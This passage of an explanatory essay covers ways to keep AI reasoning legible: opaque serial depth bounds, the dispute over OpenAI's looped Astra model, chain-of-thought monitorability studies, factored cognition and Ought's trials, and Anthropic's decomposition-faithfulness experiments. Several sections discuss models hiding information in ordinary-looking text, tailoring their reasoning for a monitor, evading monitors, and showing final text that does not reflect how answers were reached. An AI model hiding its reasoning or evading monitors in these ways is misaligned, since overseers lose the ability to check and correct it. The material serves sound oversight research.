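| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

Text length has little effect, since doubling it adds only 20 steps to the largest model. Depth also grows much more slowly than model size, because developers make models wider as well as deeper. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

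Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound in seconds. Its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower.

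Later results from the same program make that doubtful. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and only 13,750 for the larger dense version. The first figure may be an overestimate, and because both are upper bounds, they don't show which model is deeper.

### Designs that need less text

The bounds stay low because an ordinary transformer, unlike other designs, returns to readable text after every pass. The table uses a model with *L* = 50 layers and width *D* that processes *T* = 10,000 reasoning tokens. The last column omits the logarithms, and each layer or move to the next token counts as one step.

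| Design | How hidden computation continues | Depth grows like | Longest hidden run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | Up through the layers | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 50 |
| Recurrent network | Up, or across to the next token | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 10,050 |
| Latent reasoning | Up, across, and from the top back to the bottom | *L* × *T*(log *T* + log *D*) | 500,000 |
| Opaque memory | From one query to the next | No limit in *L*, *T* and *D* | Unlimited |

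In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final internal values back into its first layer instead of choosing a word. The full-bandwidth transformer has the same effect because it passes top-layer values from one token to the next. An opaque memory stores internal values that the model can read, process and write back, so the computation behind one stored item can grow with each query.

The row for recurrent networks overstates the depth of many current hybrids with running-summary layers. Software usually updates the summary one token at a time, but many of these layers have an equivalent calculation that handles all the tokens in parallel. Because depth depends on the function and not on how the software runs it, such layers increase depth moderately.

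### Deciding what counts as readable

All of these figures depend on which points a person marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point, or by looking at what training rewarded there. A model that learned to predict human writing should use words roughly as people do, but heavy training towards some other goal makes this less likely.

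Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into a stricter rule. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and want developers to publish the result for each model. Under their rule, a point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

1. Pre-training taught the model to produce material that people understand at that point. Code and images count as well as prose.
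2. Virtually everything the model can output there got its meaning from that pre-training. This excludes internal vectors, and it also excludes invented tokens with no link to human language.
3. The developer hasn't changed the model to treat the output as some other kind of data.

Without the third condition, a developer could satisfy the others by training a model to translate its internal values into long passages of text and back again, thousands of times per answer. Every step would pass through words, but the words would only be a code for the internal values.

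Training also mustn't send error signals backwards through a readable point, because they would change what passes through it in whatever way helps the later layers, and nothing would keep the result tied to human meanings.

A reviewer can check all of this before training starts, because it depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and the intended deployment. Tests of how well people can monitor a model require a finished model, so they come too late for a developer who wants to decide whether a design is acceptable before spending a lot of money on training it. People can also disagree about which tasks those tests should use.

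Sheffield and colleagues give a formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and text length *S*:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17).

A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920 steps. Doubling the context adds 60 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. The researchers found no open-weight model with written reasoning above 17,000, and little growth over recent years apart from Kimi K3, which has running-summary layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, which they attribute to a flaw in the definition, because its extra depth comes from long sequences of very small calculations.

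Because the rule settles the matter early, it ignores most of what happens in training. A model whose working turns into gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts as readable. Penalizing written reasoning doesn't change the score, nor does training a model to do several steps of its working in a single pass. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately. They expect written reasoning to be easier to keep legible if models stay shallow, and they recommend measuring monitorability separately.

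The rule also can't detect whether words carry a second meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in principle hide information in ordinary-looking text so well that no reader would detect it. So far, models have struggled to hide information from a monitor this way when researchers gave them tasks they could only do by writing out their working.

### A model that revises a whole block at once

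DiffusionGemma shows how much the choice of readable points can matter. Google DeepMind built it from the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4. It fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token at a time. Between rounds, it passes on the current tokens, which people can read, and an unreadable vector for each position that blends the candidate tokens in proportion to their probability.

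If the blends count as unreadable, all 48 rounds form one hidden computation with a depth of up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the higher figure is about three times too large for normal use.)

Engels and colleagues tested whether the blends carry anything beyond a few likely tokens by removing the information about all other tokens and running the model on benchmarks in coding, mathematics and science. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position matched the original scores, as did keeping only tokens with a probability above 3%.

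Engels and colleagues then checked how many of those tokens were recognisable, meaning that they matched or resembled the word that ended up in that position or a nearby one. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% were recognisable even in the first rounds. With the top-eight rule, many of the tokens in late rounds were not. These may be noise, because by then the model is nearly certain of its first choice, but the researchers can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

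DiffusionGemma still has high depth under Redwood's rule, because even the stripped-down blend can combine several tokens, a kind of input the model never saw in ordinary text. The two conclusions are compatible, since Engels and colleagues measured one trained model, while Redwood's rule has to cover whatever training might do to the design. A developer could strengthen the case by running the model with the stripped-down blends permanently, which the benchmark results suggest would barely reduce performance. But the exact probabilities would still get through, and they could carry extra information in the same way as the scores in a concept bottleneck.

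Even when a model's reasoning passes through readable text, the final text may not show how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to come before the reasoning. The model first settled on 9, filled in the reasoning below, and then changed the answer to 8. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of the final digit whenever that digit was 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and only then replaced it. The finished text therefore didn't show the digit that the later numbers depended on.

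Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well on tests of monitorability. This result is weaker evidence about reasoning within a single block, because the responses usually ran over many blocks and DiffusionGemma works like an ordinary model from one block to the next.

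### The dispute over Astra

Until September 2026, these questions mostly concerned research models. Early that month, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used a looped transformer in its forthcoming flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes a token. Running 32 layers twice gives as many consecutive steps as 64 layers, without the extra weights. Looping is a smaller change than latent reasoning because it doesn't pass hidden values from the end of one token's computation to the start of the next.

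The report caused immediate alarm. In a post titled *Red Alert*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) warned that the new techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that safety experts feared the method could hasten the day when people can no longer monitor the reasoning of AI agents.

Within hours of the first report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. He said the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitoring written reasoning was fragile and getting harder, for reasons that didn't depend on architecture.

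Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's paper on depth, replied that the statement left open whether Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could get better performance by running this model at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training. He also asked whether the model's ability to reason without writing was above the trend, and whether the design made it natural to add far more depth in the next model.

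Pachocki's statement is also hard to convert into a number, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. Sheffield and colleagues recommend comparing a secret model with a public one and counting both the same way. They think the models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and still fit the statement.

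OpenAI published Astra's system card, its safety report on the model, on 3 September. It reported that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, meaning that its written reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour. Sheffield and colleagues note that the cause is unclear. Greater depth could explain the result, but so could the other trends Pachocki mentioned.

Several people in the argument had been on the same side a year earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Greenblatt also co-wrote it, as did Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), who raised a different objection.

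### How low a depth limit has to be

Irving guessed that OpenAI would soon call looped transformers safe because they still write a token every so often, with only a shallow circuit in between. He thought this would be a bad argument. The circuit complexity experts he had been asking about such arguments agreed that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. If a model can do hundreds of steps between tokens, he wrote, the limit is "a fake bound", much like a company's claim that it monitors written reasoning when it doesn't give the error rate.

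A September 2026 blog post, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, interprets Irving's "hundreds" as hundreds of layers and gives some evidence for his view. Experiments on open-weight models suggest that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If that relationship held at greater depths, doubling the number of layers would make those tasks about six times as long. According to the post, however, the experiments had several confounding factors, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

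A model's ability to avoid detection may grow more slowly. The post also cites a rough estimate that, in one set of tests, a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading a monitor. By the same kind of calculation, doubling the depth would raise its success by only 26–31%. The gap between the two estimates suggests that nobody can yet tell how much risk a given depth poses.

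Researchers also count operations differently. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, had proposed that a model "primarily" reasons in text if it can perform no more than 100,000 consecutive operations without producing words, and he estimated that GPT-3 performs about 400 operations per token. Redwood's formula gives 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064 for the same model. GPT-3 could loop 250 times before reaching the limit by Roger's count, but only 12 times by Redwood's.

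The main reply to the alarm was that looping itself doesn't make a model harder to monitor if the total depth stays the same, so 32 layers run twice are no more worrying than 64 layers run once. The blog post supports this view and offers a guess that the looped version might even be slightly easier to monitor, since using the same weights twice limits what the model can do.

The argument is sound for two finished models with fixed settings, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's point. An ordinary deep model is slow and expensive to train, and nobody can add layers to it afterwards by changing a setting. But a developer can train a looped model cheaply with few loops and then try running it with more. Geiping and colleagues did this in 2025 with Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, which they trained with 32 loops on average and ran with up to 64.

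It is uncertain whether this would work for a frontier model. According to an AI-written literature summary in the blog post, some looped models become unpredictable when they run more loops than they were trained on. One small model got worse at between three and six loops and failed completely at nine. Larger models have used fewer loops. Ouro has four, and the 20-billion-parameter Loopie, the largest published looped model, has two.

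A developer can answer part of the question by stating the maximum number of loops the model used in training and the maximum it will use in deployment. If those limits are low, a claim about depth can at least cover a particular version of the model. But only tests with more loops can show whether the extra loops would make the model more capable.

### Getting more from the same depth

Depth limits how many consecutive steps a model can take without writing them out, but not how much it can do in those steps. A better-trained model may do in one pass what an older one had to write out, even if both have the same number of layers. In the company example, the older model might follow one link per layer, while the better-trained one doubles the distance with each layer.

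In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) examined four possible influences in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*: pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models. They measured two proxies for monitorability. The first was how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, which affects how much it could leave out. The second was controllability, or how far a model can control the content of its chain of thought, which affects how well it could tailor the text for a monitor.

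| Change | Observed effect |
| --- | --- |
| Lower perplexity after pre-training | Better reasoning without written working |
| Some changes of architecture | Better reasoning without written working |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase controllability |

Pachocki and colleagues rightly call these imperfect proxies. A model may be able to leave out its reasoning or tailor its text without ever doing so. The researchers still conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

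The result on reinforcement learning is less reassuring than OpenAI's earlier work. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that this ability fell quickly with more post-training (the stage that includes reinforcement learning). Both results could be right, since different kinds of reinforcement learning may have different effects. But developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning will keep this ability low.

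The result on perplexity matters most for this restriction, because lowering perplexity is the basic aim of pre-training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher draganover gathers evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without written reasoning. So a developer could keep a model's depth constant for years while its written reasoning gradually became less necessary. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how perplexity and this ability are related in its models, as OpenAI has done.

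Outside testers see a similar trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

Developers can get models to write out more of their reasoning than they need to. Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that monitoring chains of thought can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs.

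*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its output. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy one. The training improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that hadn't been altered this way. The training makes a model more likely to write useful reasoning, but it doesn't remove the model's ability to reason without writing it down. Unlike a limit on depth, the effect of this training could also wear off under later training.

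### What a developer gains by loosening the restriction

Making a model's reasoning pass through text discards a lot of information. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 151,936, so one token carries at most about 17 bits. The model's internal state at one position is a list of 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each comes to 32,768 bits, or about 1,900 times as much.

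This is a reason to expect continued interest in latent reasoning, although a model can't necessarily use all those bits well. Engels and colleagues describe natural-language reasoning as a strong local optimum, meaning that training starts from a method that already works well and would need a lot of pressure to move to a different one.

Looping offers a smaller gain, mainly in memory. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters, so a model with 7.25 billion parameters would perform like one with 10 billion. But the second run takes as much computation as the first, and doubling the parameters has usually worked better than doubling the loops for the same amount of computation. Loopie's developers say they have overcome this. A commenter on the post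 estimates that Loopie runs about 30% faster than an equivalent model without shared weights, and attributes this to better use of memory bandwidth.

If those figures carry over to frontier models, a company loses little by limiting itself to a few loops. It could still use looping, because a model with half the layers and two loops is no deeper than the model it replaces. According to the same post, The Information reported that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep Astra's written reasoning legible. If someone found a way to make hundreds of loops useful, that limit would become a much greater disadvantage, and competitors would have a strong reason to use more loops.

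## Splitting a question among people who each see only a part

In a chain of thought, one model sees the whole problem and writes every line, though a person may be able to read them all. Factored cognition is stricter because it divides a problem into many small tasks, gives each task to a separate worker who sees only that part, and lets the workers communicate only through written questions and answers. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, presented the idea in 2018, drawing on the work of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI. The first workers were people, because no model could yet answer open-ended questions well enough.

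### From a question to its parts and back

Each worker gets a question on a separate page, which Ought calls a workspace. The worker can make notes there, answer the question or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to someone else, who gets a new page and about 15 minutes. The workers share no memory, so they know only as much about the rest of the problem as is written in their own question.

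Suppose a town wants to know how soon new streetlights would pay for themselves.

| Level | Question the worker sees | What the worker does | Answer passed up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | How soon would 2,000 LED streetlights pay for themselves? | Asks for the cost and the yearly saving, then divides | 5 years |
| 2 | What would 2,000 LED streetlights cost? | Looks up a price of $300 each | $600,000 |
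| 2 | How much would the town save each year by switching 2,000 streetlights to LEDs? | Asks for the electricity saved and its price, then multiplies | $120,000 |
| 3 | How much electricity do 2,000 lamps save in 4,000 hours if each uses 50 watts instead of 150? | Calculates | 800,000 kWh |
| 3 | What does the town pay per kWh? | Looks at a bill | $0.15 |

The last worker doesn't know that the problem is about streetlights. If the real price is 10 cents, a reviewer can find the exchange with the mistake and redo only the steps above it. The saving then falls to $80,000, and the answer becomes 7.5 years.

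The time limit works a bit like a limit on opaque serial depth. Nobody can spend a week developing an understanding of the problem that they never write down, although each worker's thinking during their 15 minutes remains hidden.

Some questions are about material too long to copy into a workspace, such as a novel, so Ought's design lets workers pass pointers. A pointer is a reference that the next worker can open or pass on unopened. In a test of the restriction, everything a worker could open counts as a permitted input, even if the worker never opens it.

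### A person who consults copies of themselves

Ought's *Factored Cognition* begins with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes. If each of those copies can delegate to 100 more, 10,101 people contribute about 2,500 hours of thought, though none works for more than 15 minutes.

In 2016 Christiano described the ideal case, in which the copies never run out. Write *H*(*q*, *A*) for the answer a person gives to question *q* when they can put further questions to *A*. Then

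*A*₀(*q*) = the person's answer without help, and *A*ₙ₊₁(*q*) = *H*(*q*, *A*ₙ).

HCH is the limit of this process as *n* goes to infinity. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH" and is recursive, like the process. Christiano considered it the best available way to define what a person would conclude after ideal reflection.

Nobody can employ an endless tree of people, so Christiano proposed training models to stand in for most of it:

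1. A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of the current model. This step is called amplification.
2. Developers train a new model to give the same answers directly, which is called distillation.
3. They repeat both steps with the new model.

The hope was that oversight could improve as the system did. In each round, the overseer is a person working with many copies of the latest model, and this team should be somewhat more capable than the single model it trains. Christiano and Amodei describe this as a way for people to indirectly supervise tasks they can neither do nor judge directly.

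Distillation loses much of the legibility, however. The new model learns the tree's answers but not its steps, so it may reach the same answers in a different way. Ought's 2018 presentation acknowledged this and suggested that developers would need interpretability tools to check the new model. Developers who want a readable record have to keep running the tree, which grows exponentially with the number of levels.

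### Workers who see only a few words

A worker who can read several pages can also read something harmful, such as a misleading argument or a threat. If that message changes how the worker behaves, the worker may pass it on to others. A larger tree has more workers who might come across such a message.

Christiano's answer was low-bandwidth oversight, in which each worker sees so little that people could check every possible input in advance. He guessed that a worker with 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one with 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible pairs of words and roughly 10³⁰ possible sequences of seven or eight words. Someone checking one input a second would need about three years to check every pair. A computer checking a trillion a second would need over 30 billion years to check the longer sequences.

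A worker this limited is equivalent to a table with one row per input. If every row is acceptable, then no message can turn that worker against the others, however cleverly someone writes it. (The checkers still have to recognise a bad row, which could be hard with two words of context. A group of sound workers may also do harm that none of them can see.)

Splitting a question this way is difficult because people often know things they can't explain. A good translator reads a whole sentence and notices that one word is too formal. If each worker sees only two words, nobody sees enough to notice this, so somebody has to write out rules for tone instead. Christiano accepted that such workers would translate worse than an ordinary person and might have to learn to use outside translators safely.

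Christiano still thought that low-bandwidth workers could classify pictures, and tested this with a game. Two debaters look at a picture and argue before a judge about what it contains. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends this with a simpler claim about the lines around the left ear, and so on. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge looks at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. The game suggests that people can check a judgement in tiny pieces. But the debaters had seen the whole picture, so the game gives much less reason to think that workers who see only the pieces could make the judgement themselves.

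### How much the workers have to tell each other

A limit on what workers see also limits how much information they can exchange. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 carry about 27 bits. For some tasks, mathematicians can prove how many bits are necessary.

Ana and Ben each have a document of *n* bits that the other can't see, and they have to decide with certainty whether the documents match. The computer scientist Andrew Yao showed in 1979 that in the worst case they must exchange about *n* bits, which is hardly better than sending a whole document.

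To see why, suppose they could always manage with fewer than *n* bits. There would be fewer possible conversations than the 2ⁿ possible documents, so there must be two different documents, X and Y, that lead to the same conversation when Ana and Ben both hold X as when they both hold Y. Now give X to Ana and Y to Ben. Ana receives the same messages as if Ben also had X, and Ben receives the same messages as if Ana also had Y. They therefore have that same conversation and wrongly report a match.

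If Ana and Ben can accept a small chance of error, they need to exchange only about log *n* bits. Ana treats her document as one large number, divides it by a randomly chosen prime, and sends Ben the prime and the remainder. Ben checks whether his document leaves the same remainder. For example, 1,000 and 1,021 differ by 21, so Ben would mistake them for the same number only if the prime were 3 or 7.

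If the documents are a million bits long, Ana can choose among the primes below a trillion, of which there are about 37.6 billion. The difference between two such documents has at most a million prime factors, so Ben is wrong less than once in 37,000 tries. Ana sends 80 bits instead of a million.

Some tasks need a lot of communication even when a small chance of error is allowed. If Ana and Ben each have a diary with *n* time slots and want to know whether they share a free one, the number of bits they must exchange still grows in proportion to *n*.

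The result depends heavily on how the builder splits the task. If one worker had received page 1 of both documents, another page 2, and so on, each could have reported "same" or "different" in a single bit, and the result would have been certain. A task is hard to split when facts that need to be considered together end up with different workers. In a new problem, nobody may know which facts those are until someone has seen the whole problem.

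### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published a critique of Christiano's plan in 2018, with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky argued that good intentions in the workers don't guarantee a good system. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese characters to produce fluent replies. If those replies order a meal, his own taste in food doesn't affect what he orders. Similarly, honest workers could carry out the steps of a harmful plan that none of them understands.

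This also matters for legibility, because a reviewer could understand every message in a large tree and still not see what they add up to.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the tree would be capable enough. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic and have one day each, long enough to learn some algebra. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced neural-network training method with no everyday analogy. Perhaps they could follow rules that amount to running a powerful AI, but they wouldn't understand what they were running, and their good intentions couldn't steer it.

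Christiano replied that harm comes from particular optimisation pressures. His plan was to start with weak agents that aren't subject to those pressures, combine them without introducing such pressures, and repeat. He agreed that the plan would have failed if the workers together ended up running a harmful optimiser. His reply therefore depends on being able to detect such an optimiser, which he considered hard but not hopeless. On capability, he proposed that the two of them find simple tasks on which they expected different results and test those.

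Yudkowsky also worried about replacing people with trained imitations. He thought a model that could imitate a person exactly would already be dangerously powerful, and a less exact one might not preserve the person's good intentions. Christiano didn't expect exact imitation either. He hoped that a more capable overseer could examine how a weaker model was thinking, so that the weaker model's mistakes would make it less competent but not malicious. Language models have since learned to write much like people without first becoming superintelligent. This weakens Yudkowsky's first concern, but an inexact imitation might still not preserve the person's good intentions.

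### Solving mathematics problems by relay

Ought tested the idea with people to find out whether approaches like Christiano's were viable. Its trials of argument judging, described in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, involved no machine learning.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an earlier trial that ran from September to November 2018. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and code. Each programmer had ten minutes with a problem, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who hadn't seen them.

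The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so people working alone would probably have solved many more in the same total time. But the trial had no such comparison group, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five players.

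The longest chain had 41 players. They made good progress, but one line of the code mishandled the first digit of a number, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job they could do without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

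Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players on problems of this kind. The trial is also a fairly weak test of factored cognition. Players could read the original problem and everyone's notes, so the trial limited their time much more than what they could see. They also worked one after another instead of in a tree.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

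In the next trial, each person saw less. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders and colleagues at Ought tested whether people could judge claims about film reviews they hadn't read.

An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

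The researchers collected 2,722 judgements and analysed 49 arguments in full. They compared three versions of each argument.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

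The last version let through only one false claim, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. This tends to happen when every step of an argument must pass. Arguments in that version averaged 4.2 steps, and if judges pass a sound step 90% of the time, a sound four-step argument passes only 66% of the time.

The 69% is also optimistic, because the researchers chose each version's pass mark, and the way of combining several judges' estimates, after seeing the data. Two other reasonable choices gave 59% and 55%, and rejecting every claim would have given 51%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The second and third versions also performed too similarly to establish that splitting the argument further helped.

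One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", but the critic meant immature adults. Several remarks scattered across the review made this clear, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college. The second expert had 200 characters for rebuttals and couldn't find a short quotation that disproved the claim. As with the two documents, the relevant facts didn't all fit into what one worker could see.

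Judges also failed to notice missing evidence. In an analysis with a more lenient rule, nine false claims got through, and in eight of them judges had missed that a key part of the claim had no support.

Information could also leak between steps, because many participants judged several steps of the same argument and could remember what they had seen earlier. Ought tried to avoid such assignments and excluded judgements from people who reported a problem, but this couldn't remove the risk entirely.

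Ought concluded that the method could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle. Ought wanted to allow rebuttals in the experts' own words and to try five-level arguments, eventually about whole collections of books.

### Wentworth's objection

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that these results were predictable, because companies try to split up mental work every day and do it badly. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". His post was deliberately one-sided, and he warned readers that his considered view was more favorable.

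Wentworth mainly argues that bureaucracies work badly because coordination is difficult, even though most people in them mean well. A lawyer and a business owner will usually write a worse contract together than a business owner who knows the law, because each has knowledge the other needs and neither knows what to ask. The same problem could arise with the streetlights. If the electricity company charges a flat fee per lamp, the town saves nothing on power, but the worker who reads the bill doesn't know that this matters.

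In the discussion that followed, Wentworth added that a large tree might select for persuasive messages. A worker near the bottom could ignore the question and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is convincing enough, each worker passes it up, whether or not it is true. Low-bandwidth oversight would stop most such messages, since it is hard to persuade anyone in two words, but it would also block useful explanations.

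Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the paper on opaque serial depth, gave what seems to be the best reply. He argued that every new employee in a human organisation has to learn how the others work, whereas developers can train a model once in an elaborate way of working together and then use copies of it for all the workers. Wentworth agreed but thought that, if so, people should test such methods now. He was less convinced by the idea that copies would share goals, because models that imitate people may also imitate their habit of hiding evidence against their own answers.

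The relay trial doesn't settle the argument. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that ten minutes would be far too short for one of the harder problems and that relay would take more than 50 times as long as working alone. He was hopeful about the general approach even though he expected this result, so the result is weak evidence against his view.

Wentworth agrees that some work splits well, including production lines and competitive markets. He objects to relying on splitting for AI alignment in general, where a single part that doesn't split well could ruin the whole plan. Someone building a system for one particular task only has to determine whether that task splits well, which is an easier question.

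### From people to language models

Ought didn't run the deeper human trials it had described. According to *Ought*, a dated index of posts on the forum LessWrong, the organization was inviting people by December 2020 to test a research assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model. In September 2022 it released software for writing programs that split a task among many calls to a language model.

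Ought's tutorial *Factored Cognition*, from the same month, calls these programs recipes and gives a more modest reason for using them. Breaking a task into steps that people understand lets them supervise the reasoning directly, instead of judging only the final result. The restriction is also easier to enforce on models than on human judges, because a developer can start each model call with only the text it is supposed to see, while a person can't forget another part of the argument after seeing it.

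## Splitting a question among separate model calls

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether keeping model calls separate makes a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to the process that produced the answer. They compared ordinary chain of thought with factored decomposition, in which separate calls answer the parts of a question.

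### One question, four calls

Take the question "Did The Shins form before Paramore?", about two rock bands, with the choices yes and no.

| Call | What it sees | What it writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting | The question and the choices | "When did The Shins form?" and "When did Paramore form?" |
| Sub-answer | "When did The Shins form?" | 1996 |
| Sub-answer | "When did Paramore form?" | 2004 |
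| Final answer | The question, the choices, and both sub-questions with their answers | Yes |

Each call also gets instructions and some worked examples. If a sub-question refers to the answer to an earlier one, the model waits for that answer, writes it into the sub-question and sends the completed version to a new call. It keeps splitting and answering until it signals that it has enough information.

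The team also tested an intermediate version, in which the model writes the same kind of sub-questions and sub-answers, but all in one context. This helps separate the effect of the format from the effect of isolating the calls.

### The 2023 experiment

The test used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections. Questions in HotpotQA and StrategyQA require several steps of reasoning, OpenbookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The model was built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model.

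| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Factored decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone corrupted a step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a biasing hint (average of two tests) | 11.3 points | 16.0 points | 3.6 points |

With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model got 79.7% right. Chain of thought added 6.3 points, and factored decomposition kept only a third of that gain. Some sub-questions in factored decomposition made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them instead of rewording them.

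For the corruption test, the researchers had the model put a mistake into one step, continue the reasoning from there, and answer from the altered text. If the answer changes, the written steps must have some influence on it, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Suppose the mistake changes the date given for The Shins from 1996 to 1997. The correct answer is still "yes", so even a perfectly faithful model would keep its answer.

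Most of the improvement on this test came from writing sub-questions in a single context, which raised the figure from 9.6% to 28.7%. Isolating the calls added only another 5 points.

A corruption test can also detect copying instead of reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems, each ending with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solutions lowered a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia deleted the answer lines and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. In factored decomposition, the last sub-answer may nearly state the final answer, so copying could account for part of the 33.6%. The problem seems to fade in larger models. When Garcia put a wrong answer line after correct reasoning, seven-billion-parameter models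 from three families got at most 2% of the problems right, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

The hint tests measure influences that the model doesn't mention. In one, the user adds that they think a wrong answer is correct. In the other, the right answer to every worked example is choice A. The researchers never saw the model mention either hint in its reasoning, so a drop in accuracy means something unstated affected the answers.

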